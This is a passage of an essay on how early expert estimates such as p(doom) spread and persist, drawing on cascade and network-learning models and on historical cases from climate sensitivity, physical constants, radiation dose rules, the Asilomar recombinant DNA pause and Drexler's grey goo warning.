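Some experimental evidence is consistent with cascades. The 2021 survey cites an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices against their own information. It also cites a study that ran several separate copies of an online music market, where people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one copy was a poor predictor of its popularity in another. We would expect this if early choices strongly influenced later ones, although people may also just like listening to what others listen to.

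Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. A million people may have adopted something because of two clues, and one new public result can make the next person reconsider. In the 1992 paper's calculations for clues that are 75 percent reliable, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time if nobody publishes a clue. The figure rises to 86 percent if one clue per thousand people becomes public on average, and to 98 percent with ten. So a field that gets even occasional outside evidence should be able to recover from a bad start if people look at that evidence, though a field that studies an unprecedented disaster gets less of it.

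A p(doom) may not be able to spread by a cascade, because cascades need coarse choices, such as adopting or rejecting. If people state estimates that move even slightly with their private information, others can in principle infer that information, so they can learn more from a stated 12 percent than from a decision to take a job. But people tend to round their estimates, and others can only make the inference if they know whom each person had already listened to. Joining a field, funding it or signing a public letter is a yes-or-no choice, so cascades explain why people enter a field better than they explain the exact number people give once they are in it.

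### When agreement stops the research

In the models so far, the group's information exists at the start or arrives from outside. But scientists choose which evidence to collect, and their beliefs affect the choice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), illustrates the danger with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At first they put the chance that it's better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who think it's better try it, and both get mildly disappointing results, which would happen 16 percent of the time. If all four hear about both results, their estimates drop to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, so nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's result, her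 estimate would have dropped only to about 56 percent, and she would have kept trying the treatment.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in three arrangements, running each 10,000 times. In a cycle, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, all members exchange results with each other. Groups in a cycle found the better treatment most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the latter were much faster when they succeeded. Groups in a wheel came between the two in both reliability and speed.

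Zollman tested every possible network of three to six people to see whether having a central figure, as the wheel does, makes a group more likely to fail. The best predictor of failure was the proportion of possible connections that existed. Whether a few people had far more connections than the rest made no difference.

Zollman's result seems to conflict with Golub and Jackson's, in which the ideal network is one where everyone listens equally to everyone. But people in the DeGroot model that Golub and Jackson use already have all the evidence they will ever get, so they lose nothing by pooling it at once, whereas Zollman's researchers lose the chance to learn more if they agree too soon. In a new field, a dominant founder's error could carry too much weight in the field's estimate, and early agreement on that estimate could also discourage anyone from looking for reasons to change it.

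Later work has narrowed Zollman's result. In his simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated them with success rates of up to 70 percent for the better treatment and groups of up to 100. They found that sparse networks were more reliable only when learning was especially hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and almost no difference between the options. When learning was easier, having fewer connections only slowed it down. Many new fields do have few researchers and little data. But even the hardest of these simulations provides a steady stream of results that bear directly on the question, which nobody studying human extinction has.

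Sparse networks help a group by preserving different opinions for a while. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that reluctance to change one's mind and errors in passing on information can help for the same reason. Whether stubbornness helps depends on who is stubborn. A few stubborn researchers on the edge of Zollman's group may keep testing an idea that the rest have dropped. But in the averaging model, a stubborn founder gains influence, and if she listened to nobody, everyone would end up with her opinion.

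Slow agreement among scientists can also harm people outside the field. *How to Beat Science and Influence People (2018)* models scientists alongside policy makers and a propagandist who feeds the policy makers misleading data. In some cases the policy makers do better when the scientists agree quickly, because the propagandist has less time to mislead them, even though the scientists would be more reliable if they took longer.

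The scientists in these simulations report their results honestly, but real scientists may prefer not to stand out. *Conformity in Scientific Networks (2018)* shows that people who want to match their neighbours can get stuck in a false belief even when they share their data. It also describes an earlier model in which stated opinions were particularly uninformative when everyone was linked only to one central person. People were more likely to say what they thought when they were linked in a ring. So a central figure who does no harm in Zollman's simulations could still do harm by making others reluctant to disagree.

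### How many experts is a group worth?

Experts can make the same mistake without influencing each other at all, for example because they read the same papers. Suppose n experts have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

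m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Fifty-nine experts are worth about 9 independent ones if the correlation ρ is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5. Recruiting more experts hardly helps, because m, the equivalent number of independent experts, can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, even a thousand experts are worth fewer than 10 independent ones.

A dominant founder has a similar effect. If everyone's starting estimate is equally reliable and the founder has 5/7 of the influence, the group's final estimate is never more accurate than the average of two independent people's estimates, even if she has thousands of followers. An outsider who saw thousands of people agree on 37 percent would therefore have much weaker evidence than the number of people suggests.

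Nobody can calculate ρ for p(doom). It measures how correlated the experts' errors are, and an error is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Weather forecasters can compare their errors every day, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers can only guess at ρ from how much training, reading and conversation the experts share.

### What happens when people see each other's answers

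Two well-known experiments on social influence appear to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. When they saw the average or everyone's answers, their own answers became much more alike and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't get reliably closer to the truth.

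A simple identity explains how people can converge without the group learning anything:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of the members' answers.

Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, which is off by 10. If they talk and both settle on 110, the variance disappears and each person is closer to the truth, but the group's average hasn't changed. The two now have some reason to feel more confident, while anyone else who wants to know the answer is slightly worse off, because the original guesses at least showed how uncertain the matter was.

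Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence could improve a group's estimate. They asked over a thousand people in online networks to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Each person answered alone, then saw the average of their contacts' answers and revised twice. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in centralised ones everyone was connected to one person at the hub.

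The average answer in the decentralised networks became more accurate. The people furthest off tended to change their answers most, while the more accurate ones held firm and so gained influence over the result. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the answer of the person at the hub. This made the average more accurate if that answer pulled it towards the truth and less accurate if it pulled it away.

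The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues found that influence failed to improve the collective estimate, not that it made it reliably worse, and with twelve groups they could easily have missed a modest improvement. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect (2019)* describes the question of when influence helps a crowd as still debated. Both experiments suggest that people's answers will converge whether or not the group's estimate improves.

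The improvement in the decentralised networks depended on people having some sense of how much they knew. Someone who has never counted calories knows she is guessing, so she defers to others. It's less clear that people know when their estimates of an unprecedented danger are poor. If the most confident people in a field are no more accurate than the others, the same process gives them more influence without making the group more accurate.

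### When following a founder helps

Golub and Jackson concluded that too much attention to a few opinion leaders is bad for a group unless the leaders' information dominates everyone else's. The five-person example shows how much more accurate the founder must be, assuming that the five starting errors are independent and that nobody is biased in either direction. Her 5/7 share is ideal if her typical error is a little under a third of a follower's. The group still does better than a plain average would as long as her typical error is less than about 54 percent of a follower's, so she must be nearly twice as accurate as they are.

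With a hundred followers and the same 5/7 share, she would have to be about seven and a half times as accurate as each of them, because the plain average of a hundred and one independent opinions is already very accurate. Few people are that much better than their colleagues at anything difficult. But if the followers have little information of their own, or all share the same misconception, the plain average is much easier to beat. This is often so when a field begins. Ten newcomers who have thought about a problem for a week may well do best to adopt the view of someone who has studied it for ten years, though the case for this weakens as they learn more.

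They also have to know that she is better informed. The psychologist Albert Bandura, quoted by Bikhchandani and colleagues, says that people who aren't sure whom to copy go by signs such as age, manner of speaking and apparent success. A record of correct predictions on similar questions would be a much better sign, where one exists.

Someone can be a reliable guide to one part of a problem but not to another. A founder may know far more than newcomers about how AI systems learn but no more than they do about how governments will respond, and p(doom) depends on both. A newcomer could sensibly adopt the founder's view of how AI systems learn and keep his own view of how governments will respond, but only if she explains how each contributes to her estimate.

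## Do the first numbers a field adopts outlast their evidence?

A field may still use a founder's estimate decades after adopting it, and outsiders then have to judge whether the estimate survived because it is right or because nobody could test it. Climate science, physics and radiation protection each kept an early number or rule set by a few people, but for different reasons.

### A range from two climate models

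Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, explains that simple physics gives a little over 1°C. But warming changes the amount of water vapour, cloud and ice, which adds more warming. The total is hard to calculate, mainly because of the clouds.

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely 3°C. It had results from only two modelling groups, led by Syukuro Manabe in Princeton and James Hansen at NASA. The panel wrote that the more realistic simulations gave 2 to 3.5°C, and that it had added a margin of half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top. Manabe later recalled a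 simpler method, in which Charney took 2°C from Manabe's model and 4°C from Hansen's, then widened the range by half a degree at each end. On either account, the width of the range depended a lot on the panel's judgement.

The range reached governments through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its chair, Bert Bolin, made the range one of his main messages to the first UN climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. According to Lahn in *Boundary Objects*, modellers had used sensitivity to compare models, but once officials relied on it, people began to treat it as a measurable property of the planet, and scientists faced a new demand to estimate it more precisely.

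*Anchoring devices in science for policy* (van der Sluijs and colleagues, 1998) followed the range through two decades of assessments. The numbers stayed the same while climate science changed enormously, but scientists changed what they meant by the range, including which uncertainties it covered and how likely it was to contain the true value. The paper called the range an anchoring device, a fixed point that let modellers, other scientists and officials work together without agreeing on exactly what it meant.

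An estimate's numbers can stay the same while the confidence attached to them increases. The Charney report gave 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, which to a statistician means an even chance that the true value lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In the assessment it completed in 2014, the IPCC called the same range "likely", its term for a chance of at least two in three.

An agreed range is also convenient to keep, since anyone who changes it must explain the change to everyone who relied on it. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, warned that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed the expected outcomes in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities got too little attention.

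None of this shows that the range was wrong or that it held the research back. The IPCC did change it in 2007, raising the lower end to 2°C, but its next assessment lowered it to 1.5°C again, which restored Charney's range exactly. The IPCC lowered it because studies based on thermometer records had begun to give estimates of around 2°C, well below those from models and ancient climates, so anchoring need not explain the return to Charney's range.

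Later work suggests that the thermometer studies' estimates were too low. Hausfather describes a test by Kate Marvel and colleagues, who applied the same method to simulated climates whose sensitivity they already knew. The true average was 3.1°C, but the method gave 2.3°C, and only 1.8°C when the simulations followed the sea temperatures of recent decades. The oceans had apparently warmed in a pattern that temporarily made the climate look less sensitive.

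Models' estimates of climate sensitivity have also varied more than they would if modellers were steering them towards the accepted answer. In the generation of models that appeared around 2020, about 35 percent had a sensitivity above 4.5°C and 18 percent were above 5°C. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, so climate scientists gave them less weight.

Sherwood and colleagues (2020) combined evidence from physical processes, the thermometer record and ancient climates, and narrowed the likely range to between 2.6 and 4.1°C. When they left out any one of the three kinds of evidence, the range widened only to between 2.3 and 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. That range lies inside Charney's and is half as wide, and the central figure is the same.

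So the early range has largely survived a serious test, but the panel may still have been overconfident in 1979. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the panel's estimate of its own uncertainty was "way, way too small", given how much its members didn't know. In his view, the range has stayed about as wide since then because scientists have learned much more about the climate, which narrows it, and about how to judge uncertainty, which widens it.

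### Physicists who agreed too closely

Nobody knows the true climate sensitivity, but physicists can check the error bars on old measurements of the speed of light and the charge of the electron against far more precise modern values. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) did this for historical measurements and recommended values, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as volunteers do in psychologists' experiments on overconfidence.

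*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) traces the recommended values to 1929, when the American physicist Raymond Birge began to collect the best measurements of each constant and work out a consistent set. He gave each value a probable error, so the true value should have fallen within the stated range about half the time. The last column below divides the distance between his value and the modern one by his stated error.

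| Constant | Year | Birge's value | Modern value | Multiple of stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light (km per second) | 1929 | 299,796 ± 4 | 299,792 | 0.9 |
| Speed of light (km per second) | 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | 299,792 | 4.1 |
| Charge of the electron (10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units) | 1929 | 4.770 ± 0.005 | 4.803 | 6.6 |
| Planck's constant (10⁻²⁷ erg seconds) | 1929 | 6.547 ± 0.008 | 6.626 | 9.9 |
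| Avogadro's number (10²³) | 1929 | 6.064 ± 0.006 | 6.022 | 7.0 |

If the stated errors had been right, a miss of at least four times the probable error would have happened less than once in a hundred cases.

The electron's charge comes closest here to a founder effect. Robert Millikan measured it in the 1910s by watching charged drops of oil move through air, work that helped win him a Nobel Prize. He used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air, which made his result too low. Other physicists then used his result to calculate Planck's constant and Avogadro's number, so those values were wrong too. Physicists discovered the mistake only when they calculated the charge another way, from how crystals scatter X-rays.

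The recommended speed of light became less accurate between 1929 and 1941. Five measurements published from 1928 to 1941 all fell between 299,768 and 299,778 km per second, at least 14 km per second too low. Most had a stated error of 10 to 14 km per second, so no single result was badly out of line with its own error bar. The mistake was Birge's combined error of 4 km per second, which would have been reasonable only if the experiments had gone wrong independently. In 1941 he wrote that the value had "settled down into a fairly satisfactory 'steady' state". Within a decade, Louis Essen and others, using new techniques, got a figure about 16 km per second higher.

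In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman suggested that honest experimenters can end up agreeing with a wrong value because they look harder for mistakes when a result is far from the accepted one than when it is close. Suppose a physicist who expects 299,776 gets 299,790. She checks her apparatus, finds a fault that had added 8, and publishes 299,782. A second fault may have subtracted 10, but she has less reason to look for it now that her result is close to what she expected. If that fault exists, her correction moved her result further from the true value, even though the correction was justified.

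An equipment flaw could also explain the agreement, since several of the low measurements used similar electrical shutters to chop the light beam. Another low measurement used a rotating mirror instead, so a flaw in the shutters wouldn't explain all of them, though that result may have been low by coincidence. The published values aren't enough to determine how much of the agreement came from equipment and how much from expectation.

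Physicists were slow to notice such errors partly because of how they measured uncertainty. The statistician Youden (1961) pointed out in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories often based their uncertainty on a series of readings taken under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a reading shows how much the results scatter, but it can't reveal a fault that shifts all of them equally. An experimenter has to guess at hidden faults to allow for them. Grégis asks whether such guesses should favour safety over precision, since a wide range is less likely to be wrong but also less useful.

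### The rule that no dose is safe

Radiation protection depends on a claim about doses so small that nobody can measure their effects directly. Under the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk of cancer or genetic damage is proportional to the dose, however small, so no dose is completely safe. Under a threshold model, doses below a certain level do no harm, and under a third model, called hormesis, small doses are good for people.

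The geneticist Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. According to *Technology in scientific practice*, a 2023 history of the experiments, he first announced this in a four-page article with few data, then worked hard to persuade others that his results held for mutations in general. He spent much of his later life warning about radiation.

Muller relied on several experiments, including one by his student Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri, who found that the number of mutations depended on the total dose and not on how slowly the flies received it. The lowest rate was 0.01 roentgens a minute, at which a dose of 400 roentgens takes about four weeks. That is still a large dose, roughly 80 times what American rules now allow a worker in a year. Muller was extrapolating a long way down from such doses when he declared in his Nobel lecture in December 1946 that there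 was no threshold.

Ten years later, a 17-member genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which included Muller, recommended treating genetic damage as proportional to dose. Regulators around the world later applied the same rule to cancer.

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, a supporter of hormesis, has argued since 2009 that this was a fraud. He says that shortly before the lecture, Muller had seen unpublished results from Ernst Caspari and Curt Stern in which flies exposed slowly to a lower dose showed no clear rise in mutations. He also accuses the 1956 panel of misrepresenting the research and suppressing some members' calculations. Calabrese (2018), in *Muller's nobel prize research and peer review*, blames Muller's "many significant deceptions" for the rule's worldwide adoption. Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016), in *Epidemiology Without Biology*, are less harsh about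 motives. They write that a prestigious scientist forced the rule on the field, and that a shared blind spot has kept it there.

In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, the physicist Beyea (2017) reviewed the studies available in 1956. He found that they overwhelmingly supported a linear response for mutations and that the panel had not suppressed any calculations. The exceptions more often suggested that small doses did more harm than the rule implied, rather than less. In his view, Calabrese had misread some of the texts and paid too little attention to the statistics.

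Calabrese also attacks Ray-Chaudhuri's experiment for poor temperature control and for combining results from two strains of fly. Raman and Jha (2026), in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, reply that he ran the experiment eight times with consistent results and described its difficulties openly. Raman belongs to the university department that Ray-Chaudhuri rebuilt, and another of Calabrese's critics, the geneticist and historian Elof Carlson, was a student of Muller's. A founder's students and successors are well placed to know the work but also have reasons to defend it. Beyea's reply carries more weight because it rests on a review of the published studies that anyone can check.

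Evidence from outside Muller's laboratory also counts against the idea that he imposed the rule on his own. *William Jackson Schull and mutation studies on human cohorts* quotes Schull, a geneticist who studied the children of atomic bomb survivors, recalling that by the autumn of 1945 experiments on flies, maize and wasps already pointed to a linear response. According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, a 2026 history, Muller also served on many radiation committees with Theodosius Dobzhansky, who disagreed with him about what mutations do to a population.

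Calabrese's narrower claim, that Muller used his influence to get the rule accepted, is harder to dismiss. He made it in a letter published by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, replying to an adviser to the journal *Science* who had said that the rule now rests on many more papers than Muller's. Calabrese answered that he had never said it rested on Muller's research. His claim could be true even if the rule is correct. A Nobel laureate who said there was "no escape" from a conclusion surely made it harder to question, whatever he had read the month before. Such influence can help explain how the rule spread, but finding out whether small doses cause cancer requires studies of people who received them.

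### What later studies found

Those studies have replaced most of the original evidence. The 1956 panel worried about damage to future generations, but research on the children of atomic bomb survivors has found no clear sign of it. The rule now rests mainly on cancer in people who were themselves exposed. Among the survivors, deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays, a unit of absorbed radiation. Below that level, the effect can't be distinguished from ordinary variation in cancer rates.

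Nuclear workers provide a better test of low doses because they receive small amounts of radiation over many years. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed 309,932 of them in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. Few workers received close to a gray. At 100 milligrays the increase would be about 5 percent, which would raise a 20 percent lifetime chance of dying from solid cancer to about 21 percent. At 10 milligrays the increase would be about 0.5 percent, which even a study of this size could easily miss.

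When Richardson and colleagues looked only at doses below 100 milligrays, the risk per unit of dose was about twice as high as across all doses, though the estimate was less certain. They had no direct records of smoking for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the results only modestly. The results are hard to reconcile with a threshold near 100 milligrays, but they don't rule out a much lower one.

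When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, last revised its main radiation standards in 1991, it said it was not "firmly established" that very low doses have health effects, or that any such effects are proportional to the dose. It adopted the linear model as a policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold below which radiation is harmless. This puts the burden of proof on the model's critics, who would need data that are almost impossible to collect, so a default like this can last indefinitely even if everyone who defends it is honest.

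In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model. In May 2025 President Trump, who wants to quadruple American nuclear power, ordered it to reconsider. In the order, he said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would keep the linear model and the existing dose limits because the agency found no agreed alternative and no scientific consensus on a threshold. It cited a 2020 review which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, or about 10 milligrays of the radiation most workers receive. The annual limit for workers is 5 rem.

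The proposal would, however, abolish the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the limit. The NRC argues that inspectors and companies have treated the requirement as a duty to keep cutting doses regardless of cost. Companies would instead have to take set precautions as doses approached the limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the agency is weakening protections after confirming the science behind them. The NRC planned to finish the rule in November 2026.

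The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a government can accept the linear model and still decide that some risks are too small to be worth reducing. We learn more from the agency keeping the model despite orders from a president who wanted it dropped than from the decades in which it faced little pressure, but we still learn very little about doses below 1 rem.

### When survival counts as evidence

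A number that has lasted for decades gains credibility only to the extent that a wrong number would have been found out. In terms of odds,

odds that it is right, given that it survived = odds beforehand × P(survives | right) / P(survives | wrong).

Suppose a field's first number is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a correct number always survives. If later research would expose a wrong number nine times out of ten, a number that survives has about a 91 percent chance of being right. If research would expose it only one time in ten, the chance is just 53 percent, no matter how many years have passed or how many people have repeated the number.

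Climate sensitivity is close to the first situation, since researchers had several kinds of evidence that could have moved the range a long way, yet they ended up near where they began. The speed of light in 1941 was closer to the second. Experimenters had measured it repeatedly, but they knew the accepted answer and may have checked their apparatus with that answer in mind. For radiation, the answer depends on the dose. Studies could have exposed a large error at 200 milligrays, but could hardly have exposed any error at 1 milligray.

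By the same reasoning, critics who show that a famous person set a number on thin evidence, and that people kept it out of habit, remove a reason for believing it. They don't give a reason to think the truth is lower or higher. Charney's panel was about right, though it relied on two groups' models and a rough allowance for error. Millikan's experiment was excellent, but his answer was wrong by more than six times the error Birge later assigned to it.

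## What became of warnings given by a field's own founders?

Founders sometimes warn about the technology they helped start, as several founders of deep learning have done. Outsiders find such a warning hard to judge, because the founder usually knows more than the critics and often has a stake in what people believe. The biochemist Paul Berg warned about recombinant DNA in 1974, and the engineer Eric Drexler warned about self-replicating machines in 1986. Within about five years, biologists had tested much of what Berg feared and largely stopped worrying. Nobody could run a comparable test on Drexler's machines, so money and reputation had more influence on what became of his warning.

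### The pause in genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, then telephoned Berg to object to combining a tumour virus with a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn.

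By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to splice DNA, using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Other laboratories asked for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the hazards, and he picked its members. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They acknowledged that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They gave no probability and asked the NIH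 to organise experiments to evaluate the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how recombinant DNA work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that laboratories use four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk.

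| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
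| High | some work with organisms that cause disease | air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were meant to die outside the laboratory, and researchers had to test this before relying on it. The organisers did not want anyone to clone toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens yet. They called the four levels interim and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more. The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as temporary rules, and the agency issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

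### Who was in the room

Berg took suggestions but chose the participants himself. Nearly all the scientists were molecular biologists, who knew the new methods well but much less about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, thought the meeting also needed ecologists.

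Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this work wisely on their own. The letter called for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers could have asked health, labour and environmental organisations to take part. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, notes that Krimsky also recognised that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

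The molecular biologists at the meeting had a reason to play down the danger, since they wanted to get back to work, but Anderson complained that they exaggerated it. He thought they didn't know how hard it is for a laboratory strain to cause an epidemic, because they had never handled epidemic diseases. A narrow group can therefore seriously overstate or understate a danger, and knowing what its members stand to gain isn't enough to tell which.

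A stronger criticism is that the founders defined the danger too narrowly. They concentrated on accidents, and their final statement doesn't mention weapons. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons, though most people at Asilomar couldn't have known. Evidence that a weakened bacterium is harmless can't rule out this danger, because a weapons designer would choose a dangerous one.

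### Why biologists stopped worrying

For a laboratory accident to cause an epidemic, the bacteria had to escape, survive in people or the environment, and either spread or pass their new genes to bacteria that could. The genes then had to do harm. Researchers could study most of these steps separately and cheaply, without risking an epidemic.

Anderson and his colleague William Smith gave volunteers *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, to test its survival and gene transfer. They presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A panel there had also estimated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but its report was too long for participants to absorb in time. In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed similar reasoning and dismissed the idea that K-12 might become an epidemic pathogen.

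Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had been more worried than the founders. In 1974 he promised to stop some of his experiments and sent out a 16-page memorandum urging tighter limits. What he then learned while building a severely weakened strain of K-12 changed his mind, and in 1977 he told the NIH that he no longer thought putting foreign DNA into such strains endangered the public. His reassurance is better evidence than that of someone who had never believed in the danger.

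In the same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make a working protein in *E. coli*. NIH scientists also tested the fear about tumour viruses by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and feeding the living bacteria to mice. The mice didn't become infected. The scientists tested only one virus, but they had chosen it because mice catch it very easily.

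Years of work without an outbreak also reassured people more than they should have. If genetic engineering caused an outbreak once every T years on average, the chance of a decade without one would be e^(−10/T). That is about 4 percent if outbreaks happen every three years, but 90 percent if they happen once a century. A decade without an outbreak is good evidence against frequent outbreaks but almost no evidence against very rare ones. Laboratories were also taking precautions during those years, so the lack of outbreaks couldn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. Fredrickson adds that nobody should use the later safety record to judge the people at Asilomar, since they didn't have it.

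The NIH substantially relaxed its rules only at the end of 1978, and most of the controls were gone by the early 1980s. But Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, credits Asilomar with safety rules still in force in the United States.

Evidence wasn't the only reason for the change. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) argues that much was still uncertain when the United States and Britain relaxed their controls, and that pressure from the new biotechnology industry helps to explain why they did. The comparison is useful because scientists in both countries had the same evidence. In Britain, trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on the advisory committee, and British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. The policies then grew similar again as both governments worried about foreign competition.

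So politics affected how quickly the rules changed, and probably how far. But the tests had given biologists good reason to think that an accidental epidemic from K-12 was very unlikely, regardless of what industry wanted. The founders also didn't insist that the field keep acting on their early fears. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter, yet at Asilomar he called for an end to the pause and was one of the four or five people who voted against the final statement.

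### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build things by putting molecules in exact positions. He thought they could cure diseases, make almost anything cheaply, and build more assemblers. If each assembler copied itself every thousand seconds, and had enough energy and raw material, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that machines like this might get loose, outcompete living things and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario grey goo.

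*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the scenario to a much wider audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that Drexler's book first made him optimistic. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 another physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical, which "radically changed" his opinion. He reread Drexler, decided that the danger was even greater than Drexler had thought, and wrote that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

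Each time, Joy deferred to people he respected on a subject outside his own work. That was reasonable, but a circuit made of molecules is far from a machine that can build a copy of itself, so the news from 1999 should have changed his mind less than it did. He also repeated early estimates of the kind now called p(doom), including the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent. The 20 years have passed without anyone building an assembler.

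Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who campaigned for a national research programme in nanotechnology. In 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers couldn't work. He said that to place one atom, a machine would also have to control all the atoms around it, which would take many fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

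*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. He said his machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together in the right position, and that enzymes already build molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make steel or silicon. Drexler said that his factories wouldn't contain enzymes, and that controlling the position of each molecule would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

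Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley's last objection was fair, because only experiments could show how many reactions a machine can control by position alone, and neither man had done them. Other researchers had used microscope tips to move atoms and form single bonds, which proved that some steps were possible but not that anyone could combine enough of them to build a factory.

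### Money and a name

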